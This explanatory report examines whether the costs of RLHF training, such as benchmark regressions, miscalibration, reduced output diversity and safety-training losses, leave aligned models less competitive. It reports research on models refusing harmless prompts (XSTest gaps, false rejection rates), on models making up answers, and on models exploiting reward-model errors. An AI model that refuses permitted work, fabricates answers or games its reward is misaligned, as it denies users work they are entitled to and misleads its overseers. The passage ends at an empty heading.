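# Whether the costs of human-feedback training matter for the competitiveness of aligned models

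## How human-feedback training works and why it narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. It makes a model much easier to use, but it can also lower some benchmark scores, distort the model's confidence and make its answers more alike. These drawbacks matter for competition if they cause a developer who aligns models this way to fall behind one who does not.

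### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues half a sentence the way a web page might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to an executive order on social services, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models identify Bush, but their answers differ in form.

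Post-training covers every step between a base model and a released chat model. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. About 40 contractors responded to roughly 13,000 prompts with the kind of answers they would want to see, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. This is the same next-word training as before, but on better-chosen text.

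The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, which is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Only the difference between two answers' numbers is meaningful. It is the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, so a difference of 0 means that the labeller is equally likely to pick either, and a difference of 1 means that the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the reward model captures something like a majority taste.

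In the last step, which uses no new human labels, the fine-tuned model generates answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training also subtracts a penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) for drifting from the fine-tuned model's probabilities. The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements, and a language model optimised hard against it will end up exploiting its errors.

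*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the ratio of the model's new probability for an answer to its old one as an implied reward.

### The reward-tilting formula

RLHF and DPO aim at the same optimum, and that optimum has an exact form. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) for the reward, and β for the price of drifting. The training looks for the distribution π that maximises

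$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one and equals 0 if it has not moved at all. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Require the probabilities to sum to 1, differentiate with respect to each of them, set the result to zero, and what comes out is that log π equals log π_ref plus r/β plus a constant. Without the logarithms:

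$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z only makes everything add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(2), or about 3.69, while the other two keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 4.19 gives 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. Other values of β give more or less of the same:

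| β | First answer | Second | Third | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4% |

The optimum puts a probability of 0.88 on the first answer, even though only that answer is rewarded, because going higher would add more penalty than reward. At β = 0.5, the unchanged model scores 0.5 on the objective. Putting all the probability on the first answer gives the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of about 0.35, for a score of 0.65. The tilted distribution scores 0.72.

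In this example, the most likely answer is the same before and after training, the second answer is still one and a half times as likely as the third, and no new answer has appeared. A benchmark that takes only the model's most likely answer would therefore give the same score. But the probability of that answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.88, so someone who asks twice now gets two different answers about a fifth of the time, down from three-fifths.

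Suppose the three answers are rival claims, and the starting model was right to give the first a probability of 0.5. On a hundred questions like this, the first claim is true fifty times, and training does not change that. If the labellers liked it for being fluent or well organised, the reward carried no information about truth, so the whole increase to 0.88 is overconfidence.

Labellers sometimes do know the answer, and then some increase in the preferred answer's probability is warranted. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence that updates it. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the strength of the evidence determines the size of the multiplier, but here the developer sets it by choosing β. At β = 1, the multiplier equals the labellers' own odds, 73 to 27. At β =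 0.5, it equals those odds squared, so if two answers started out equally likely, a 73% preference among labellers leads the model to choose the preferred answer over the other 88% of the time. The procedure doesn't check whether the labellers were reliable enough to justify this.

As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the starting model could produce (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model. If the reward captured human preferences exactly and one answer were the best, a pure reward maximiser would give only that answer. The penalty preserves some of the variety, and Rafailov and colleagues list this among its purposes.

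Real models may also end up narrower than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training in which an answer is either valid or invalid. A neural network often cannot represent the ideal tilted distribution, but it can easily represent one that puts nearly all the probability on a single valid answer. That distribution earns almost the full reward, so when β is small, training tends to move towards it. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and does not estimate the size of the effect in practice.

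In the InstructGPT recipe, the starting model π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first step, not the base model. If supervised fine-tuning has already removed some variety, the penalty keeps the model close to that narrower starting model and does nothing to restore the lost variety.

### Measuring confidence and variety

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its claims are true. About 70 out of 100 claims that it gives 70% should be true. The probabilities can be implicit, as when a model puts 0.88 on one option of a multiple-choice question, or stated in words, as in "I am 90% sure". The tilting formula applies directly to implicit probabilities. Labellers can like or dislike a stated probability as they would any other text, so stated probabilities can be miscalibrated independently of the implicit ones.

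*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes this in one number. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfect score is zero. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

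The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

ECE measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, while the Brier score also depends on how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events happen, has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.25, where a perfect score is 0. Their forecasts are useless because they don't show which events are more likely. In the worked example, where the favourite is true half the time, tilting raises the ECE on that claim from 0 to 0.38 and the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.39.

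*Output diversity* is how much a model's answers to the same open-ended prompt differ in content. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) draw 16 answers per prompt, convert each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and average the distance between pairs. They also compute a Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of distinct answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and 16 entirely unrelated ones score 16. If the three answers in the worked example had nothing in common, their Vendi score over many draws would fall from about 2.8 to 1.6. Counting different words would measure diversity less well than either method, because a model can phrase one idea in many ways.

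A base model's answers are diverse partly because many of them are wrong in different ways. Training is meant to remove these wrong answers, so some loss of diversity is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measure diversity among only the correct answers, on tasks where a program can check them.

### What a comparison with the base model measures

The formula describes one step of training, but most published comparisons cover all the steps together. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares base models from Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families with the developers' released chat versions, and finds the chat versions much worse calibrated. The paper attributes this to "instruction tuning", which a footnote defines as any alignment-related post-training. The comparison is a good measure of how post-training as a whole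 affects calibration, but it cannot show how much of the damage human feedback caused.

In 2022 human feedback was the main part of the training that turned a base model into a chat model. By Lambert's account it is now one of three components, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Tülu 3's training used all three: about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them synthetic text from other models such as GPT-4o; about a million preference pairs; and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek relied mainly on checkable tasks to train its reasoning model R1 and added general preference rewards only in the final round. A gap between a base model and its chat version could now come mainly from any of the three components.

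Narrowing alone also doesn't show that human feedback caused it. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as versions of one problem that differ in where the reward comes from. In each, the model is trained to increase reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In this formulation, a reward for correct sums tilts the distribution of answers in the same way as a reward for pleasing answers. The formulation is slightly too simple, because the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, an open model family, used checkable rewards with no drift penalty.

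Isolating the effect of human feedback requires checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved after each training stage. Olmo 3's developers released theirs, and Karouzos and colleagues used them to follow two lines of models, Think and Instruct, trained with the same sequence of methods on different data. DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in Think and 23% in Instruct, largely because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the diversity Think had to lose. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a second stage-by-stage comparison, found that diversity dropped at every stage, including supervised fine-tuning.

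The 4% and the 23% both come from DPO, so neither figure is "the effect of DPO". How much a training stage removes depends on what the stage before it left. The Instruct line also started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the base model. A GPT model judged some of the Instruct line's preference pairs, whereas InstructGPT used human rankings, so this is evidence about preference training in general and only loosely about feedback from people.

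Comparing InstructGPT's supervised version with its reinforcement-learned one is cleaner, because the rankings came from human labellers. But InstructGPT was made by applying a 2022 training method to GPT-3, and Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models since then have not published full details of their training. For those models, the overall difference between the base and chat versions is often the best evidence available. Even that difference may understate how much human feedback narrows a model's answers, because a later training stage can undo some of an earlier one's narrowing, as reinforcement learning did slightly in the Think line.

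## What it means for an aligned model to be competitive

A developer that uses an alignment method is competitive if it can keep up in performance, cost and time with one that does not. An alignment tax is a narrower concept, the extra cost of aligning one model compared with a stated alternative. A model with a large tax can keep all its customers if every other model on sale carries the same tax, and even a small tax can lose customers if a rival has found a way to avoid it.

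### Kinds of competitiveness

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does than the unaligned one on some capability. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to labellers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

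Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the same work would take up a smaller share of a bigger model's budget. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 but later took only about three, once OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike doesn't expect these savings to last indefinitely, because the same techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

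A newer figure is of the same order. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives a computing cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning stage, which is about 5% of the $5.576 million for its base model. Since R1's training relied mainly on checkable tasks, the share spent on human preferences was presumably smaller still. These figures leave out salaries, though, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's claims about its costs.

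Two older schemes divide the subject differently. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates training competitiveness (can a team with a reasonable lead afford this training method without throwing the lead away?) from performance competitiveness (can the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?). Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asks how a system compares with its rivals in performance, in the cost of building and running it, and in the date by which someone can build it. The three schemes line up roughly like this:

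| Where a developer may fall behind | Leike | Hubinger | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of results | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Cost of running the model | Performance tax, as extra compute | Performance, by implication | Cost |
| Cost of building it | Development tax | Training | Cost |
| Delay | Time-to-deployment tax | Training | Date |

Definitions of competitiveness differ most in how they treat running costs. In the LessWrong comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo accepts that cost and date competitiveness together roughly equal training competitiveness, but only because he expects running costs to matter much less than building costs for who controls the future. That may be right for the contests he had in mind, but a company selling a chat model pays to run it every time someone asks a question, so running costs have to count here.

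The schemes also differ in that Leike's taxes are amounts, while Hubinger's training test is pass or fail and depends on the size of a team's lead. A team that is a year ahead would keep its lead after a three-month delay, but a team that is a month ahead would lose it. Kokotajlo adds that the kind of contest matters. If the first system past some threshold could improve itself fast enough to dominate everyone else, a project whose system was twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days late. In a slow contest for customers, the same project would win easily.

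### Pricing a performance loss in compute

A two-point drop on a benchmark is a poor measure of financial cost, so Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

Leike's examples use best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model or some other check picks the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match an unaligned model, it does twice the work, and the alignment tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%.

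The second figure should be 30%. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each answer costs one unit. The unaligned model spends 100 units. The aligned model spends 90 on the easy tasks and 40 on the ten hard ones, which makes 130. Leike's 40% includes the first answer to each hard task, which the developer would have paid for anyway. Counted that way, best-of-2 would be a 200% tax. (40% would be correct if the system wrote one answer, threw it away and then wrote four new ones.)

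In general, the tax is the affected tasks' share of computing, times n − 1. That share can be much larger than their share of the number of tasks. If the ten hard tasks each need answers three times as long, they account for 30 of the original 120 units of computing, and the tax rises to 75%. The calculation also assumes that the system can tell which tasks are hard and that choosing the best answer takes no computing.

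Sometimes a weaker model can't match a stronger one, however much compute it uses. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark. They kept the programs that passed the benchmark's own tests and ran them on a more thorough hidden set. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time on its first try, and only 75% of a weaker model's passing programs are right. More sampling won't let the weaker model catch up, because the tests don't separate its correct programs from the wrong ones that also pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through if the judges share blind spots. Stroebl and colleagues compared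 different models, not aligned and unaligned versions of one model, so their result shows that extra compute may fail to close a gap between models, but not that it usually fails to make up for alignment losses.

The measure also gives very different values for different kinds of loss. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, training left the most likely answer unchanged, so the tax on a benchmark that scores only that answer is zero. But the second answer's probability fell from 0.30 to 0.07, so seeing it takes about 14 draws on average, up from 3.3, a tax of about 320%. Resampling doesn't fix calibration at all, because every extra answer comes from the same overconfident distribution.

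### How much extra cost buyers tolerate

Leike suggests that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, particularly for models sold through an API (the interface that lets software call a model), where switching is easy. Buyers currently accept much larger differences. Taboga reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a composite benchmark, and that Opus cost 54% more to run on it. But Opus was 1.8 times as fast, so some buyers had a reason to pay more.

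*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, so it probably understates how buyers would react if one model's price rose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and the rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI tools. This is a small sample of stated intentions, but losing a fifth of paying customers to competitors would hurt the provider.

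Buyers switch models when the price difference is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga estimates that the closed models of the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their traffic nearly tripled. A seller with some other advantage could probably survive a 10% alignment tax, but the same tax could be decisive between two models that are otherwise nearly identical.

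### Compared with what?

A chat model usually competes with other chat models, so comparing it with its own base model shows what post-training changed but not whether the developer is losing to competitors.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, tested three chat models that different developers had made from the same base, Llama 3.1 405B:

| Chat model | Average on other skills | Safety score |
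|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 78.1 | 86.8 |
| Nous Hermes 3 | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |

Meta's model scores 3.7 points higher than Hermes 3 despite being much safer by this measure, and 1.9 points lower than Tülu 3, which is about as safe. Neither gap isolates the effect of Meta's safety training, because the recipes differ in many ways and Lambert and colleagues built the test suite while developing Tülu 3. But the table shows that a worse recipe can put a developer further behind its competitors than selling a safer model does.

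Comparing a chat model with a copy that has fewer safety limits would isolate the effect of those limits. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes this comparison for refusals by four chat models. On the hard part of XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, the aligned versions refused an average of 5.8 percentage points more often than the unaligned ones in English. The gaps ranged from 14 points more for Google's Gemma-3-27B to one point less for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

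Market evidence about rivals with looser restrictions is harder to interpret. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. Leike cites this as a possible example of a performance tax, but notes that the products differed in other ways. On OpenRouter, *State of AI* found that closed models' share of roleplay traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year, as users moved to open models. The study attributes this partly to looser content filters, but open models are also cheaper and easier to customise.

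These cases concern what a developer trains a model to refuse. A rival can use just as much human feedback but reward different answers. If customers leave for such a rival, they do so because of the content policy, so their departure is not evidence about whether human-feedback training itself makes a model less competitive.

### When every seller bears the cost

Suppose a base model is worth $100 to a typical buyer. Post-training takes away $10 of that by making the answers less varied, and adds $40 by making the model easier to use. If every seller offers a chat model worth $130, they all bear the $10 loss, so it puts none of them at a disadvantage. If one of them then finds a method that loses only $4, its model is worth $136 and the others are behind by the $6 difference between the methods, not the whole $10. Hubinger makes a similar point about expensive reinforcement learning, arguing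 that if nobody can build a powerful system without it, it doesn't matter that plain language modelling is cheaper.

If a rival sells access to a base model at the same price, the typical buyer still prefers the chat model by $30. But a forecaster who writes careful prompts might gain only $5 from the easier interface. The chat model would then be worth $95 to that forecaster, who would choose the base model instead. The chat seller would lose the forecasters and keep everyone else. It could win the forecasters back by also selling a base model, but then it would be competing for them with an unaligned model.

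This second market already exists on a small scale. Meta published the base weights of Llama 3.1 in three sizes, and Tülu 3 started from them. Taboga argues that only a small share of buyers can turn published weights into a working service, because that takes specialised chips, machine-learning staff and monitoring. Most buyers are therefore realistically choosing between chat models.

A loss that competing models share can still give a newcomer a chance to win users. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) models people who use AI tools to compete with one another, and tests the model on Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is valid and nobody else gives it. Suppose tool A always gives a valid answer, but two people using it give the same answer half the time. Tool B's answers are valid only 70% of the time but never match anyone else's.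 Someone playing against people who don't use A should choose A. Against one opponent who uses A, however, A scores 0.5 on average and B scores 0.7. Raghavan found the same pattern with real language models. The best model depended on how much competition there was, and his results suggest that "worse" models would keep some of the market. This advantage exists only where people lose out by giving the same answer as others, as in marketing or fiction, and not where someone wants a correct tax return.

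### Who bears the cost

The developer pays directly for labellers and delays, but problems for users affect its business only if users notice them and have a better alternative. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. A developer that trains its model to refuse when it doesn't know may therefore lose customers to one whose model makes up an answer. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. By contrast, an overconfident answer can harm the user without losing the developer a sale, because the user may never find out that the confidence was unjustified.

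The burden also varies between users. *Who Pays More for Safety?* reports that extra refusals averaged 5.8 points in English and 8.0 in Arabic, so an English-speaking buyer comparing two products would underestimate the burden on an Arabic speaker.

Third parties are people affected by a model who neither sell it nor chose to use it. Many safety limits exist to protect them, for instance by refusing to help a user defraud someone. These limits inconvenience the user for the potential victim's benefit, so a buyer who cares only about their own use has a reason to prefer a rival without them. By contrast, a seller whose model makes people's answers more alike may lose very little business, since much of the harm falls on people other than the customer deciding whether to buy. In Raghavan's model, each person who picks a popular answer makes it worth less to everyone else who picked it, and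 because nobody takes that harm into account, people end up with less variety than would be best for them as a group.

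## Losses on standard benchmarks

In early work on human feedback, the alignment tax mostly meant a drop in test scores. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) reported that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models. Three months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported some large losses.

### InstructGPT's regressions

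Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on public tests. SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the likeliest continuation of a short text, and a fourth test is translation from French to English. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), when each prompt included some solved examples:

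| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

After plain reinforcement learning, the model was 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below on translation. It did worse than even the smallest GPT-3, which has 1.3 billion parameters and scored 58.9 on SQuADv2 and 31.4 on translation. Some other scores went up. Accuracy rose from 61% to 71% on RTE, a test of judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

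The supervised column is only a rough guide to where the losses began, because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a different model. OpenAI trained the model in the column for 16 passes over the demonstrations, and the starting model for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

The last column shows the effect of OpenAI's fix. At each step of reinforcement learning, the team applied one update to raise the reward and another to raise the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. The SQuADv2 score recovered completely and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, but DROP remained 2 points below GPT-3 and translation 3 points below. The extra text doubled the training time, but the run still used only about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3.

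A stronger drift penalty was not a good substitute. When the team raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3B model, the reward fell a lot and the reading scores still didn't recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to limit changes in how the model handles a French sentence.

### Model size and pressure for reward

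Anthropic's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that the effect depended on model size. It averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Human-feedback training lowered the average for small models. For models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised the average when the prompt contained no solved examples and made little difference when it did. TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, was an exception to the gains. Among models already fine-tuned on Python code, the training likewise made the small ones worse at programming and the larger ones better, although the feedback contained very little code.

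The large models gained only when the prompt contained no examples. This suggests that training made them better at working out what kind of answer a question required, which a base model can also learn from a few examples. The feedback data may partly explain the small models' losses, because Bai and colleagues collected it on answers from 52B models.

With InstructGPT, though, plain reinforcement learning lowered the 175B model's scores more than the smaller models' on all four tests in the table. On translation, the 175B model lost 13.4 points, the 1.3B model 9.7, and the 6B model 5.5. OpenAI used a 6B reward model at every size, and Anthropic had no supervised stage, so the disagreement has several possible explanations and there is no clear way to choose between them.

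The losses also depend on how strongly a developer optimizes for reward. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) taught a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, to follow instructions, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own best-of-n answers, as scored by a reward model. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

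Lin and colleagues measured these losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, so supervised fine-tuning cannot have caused them. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and restricting which changes training could make. All of these reduced the losses but lowered reward somewhat, and averaging the weights from before and after training gave the best trade-off overall. Rehearsing pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much rehearsal text as preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest this was because the rehearsal text covered only about 0.01% of the original training data.

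### Forgetting, answer format and refusals

A model can score lower without having lost a skill. It may give the right answer in a form that loses marks, or it may decline to answer.

On DROP, a correct answer can lose points because of its format. One question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The scoring measures word overlap, so "People aged 25 to 44" would get about 0.75 out of 1. OpenAI also cut off every answer at the first line break, so a model that began with an introductory line could score close to zero.

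Solved examples show a model what form the answer should take, and on DROP they removed most of the loss. The repaired InstructGPT scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 without examples but only 1.9 points below with four example passages, so it must have kept most of the skill. On translation, it was 4.6 points behind without examples and still 3.2 behind with them, which looks more like forgetting.

Tests that use a model's probabilities instead of its written answers have a related problem. Bai and colleagues found that their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as plain language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. A bias test that compares the probabilities of such words would compare two very small numbers, and the result would be mostly noise.

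Refusals can lower a score even when the model's weights are unchanged and it has forgotten nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test their 175B model trained with plain reinforcement learning. It gave true and informative answers 75% of the time. When they told it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, that figure fell to 59%, although the share of true answers rose from 76% to 94%.

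Training that rewards caution could have the same effect as that instruction, and a test that counts every non-answer as an error would make the caution look like lost knowledge. One way to avoid this is to count refusals separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) does so with a false rejection rate, or how often a model withholds an answer to a harmless prompt.

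### Newer chat models

Changes on knowledge tests are now small. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the scores of the seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models that Hu and colleagues examined changed by three points or less in post-training, and the average change was close to zero. In the Gemma-3 family, the two smaller models gained and the two larger ones lost, the reverse of the pattern at Anthropic in 2022.

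Even a narrow change of style can affect behaviour that the developer wasn't trying to change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, which answered instructions with long bulleted lists, to write short Korean prose. Fine-tuning on 519 rewritten answers cut the median length from over 1,300 characters to 152, and the model included risk warnings about 22 percentage points less often in answers about investments. Most of this drop was due to the shorter length, because when Han set the length of the answers directly, the gap shrank to 3–5 points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer.

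The same training made the model 2.3 percentage points more likely to answer questions whose context was too ambiguous to settle them, compared with control models trained on the same prompts with the original long answers.

Han trained the style with supervised fine-tuning on rewritten text, so the results show what a change of style can do but don't measure the effect of human feedback. Han also could not confirm which checkpoint had produced each set of investment answers, so those figures are somewhat uncertain.

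### Safety training and reasoning scores

Losses are much larger when researchers add safety training to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on worked solutions. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. Each response in DirectRefusal is a short stock line of thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning.

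| Model | AIME24 (contest mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The 10-point drop on AIME24 amounts to three problems, since the test has only 30. It isn't clear from the scores whether DirectRefusal destroyed mathematical skill or taught the model to stop thinking too soon. The second seems quite possible, since every training example had a short, fixed line of thought.

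These losses didn't come from human feedback either. Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, for five passes, in what they call a simplified pipeline. By contrast, DeepSeek says the last stage of R1's training aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

The losses also varied a lot with how well the training data matched the model. One of DeepSeek's 32B reasoning models lost 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal but only 1 point with SafeChain, whose text came from a related DeepSeek model. But SafeChain also improved safety less, reducing the model's harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points with SafeChain without becoming any safer, so poorly matched training text is a more likely cause of its loss than a tradeoff with safety.

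Later papers propose ways to remove the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) refines the safety data and reviews other approaches, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) replaces plain imitation of safe answers with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify, using examples of moderate difficulty.

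Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning from the model just before safety training, which allows for a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as something that "inevitably" happens, and says that earlier remedies left a slight loss. That is weaker evidence than "inevitably" implies, because other remedies may still remove a loss that two or three did not.

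### Why a remaining loss is hard to see

Reasoning training added 22.6 points to the average in the table above, and safety training took 7.1 away. Comparing only the first and last rows hides this loss, because the average still rises from 40.8 to 56.3.

A commercial developer's training could hide a loss caused by human feedback in the same way. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks trains much the same skills that popular benchmarks test, so it tends to raise the scores that would otherwise show a loss. Translation and reading comprehension, where InstructGPT lost most, may benefit less from that training, so a remaining loss would be easier to find there.

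Checkpoints from each stage of training provide useful but incomplete evidence. If training on checkable tasks comes after preference training, it may repair the damage, leaving no performance tax in the finished model. The repair may still have required extra computing, which is a development tax. To measure the full tax, a developer would have to train a second model in the same way but without human feedback, then compare the two models' scores and training costs. That is expensive, and few developers have a commercial reason to do it.

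Training on checkable tasks and reasoning data can also cause losses. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Han cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models about 24% worse at abstaining when they should.

### How serious the losses are now

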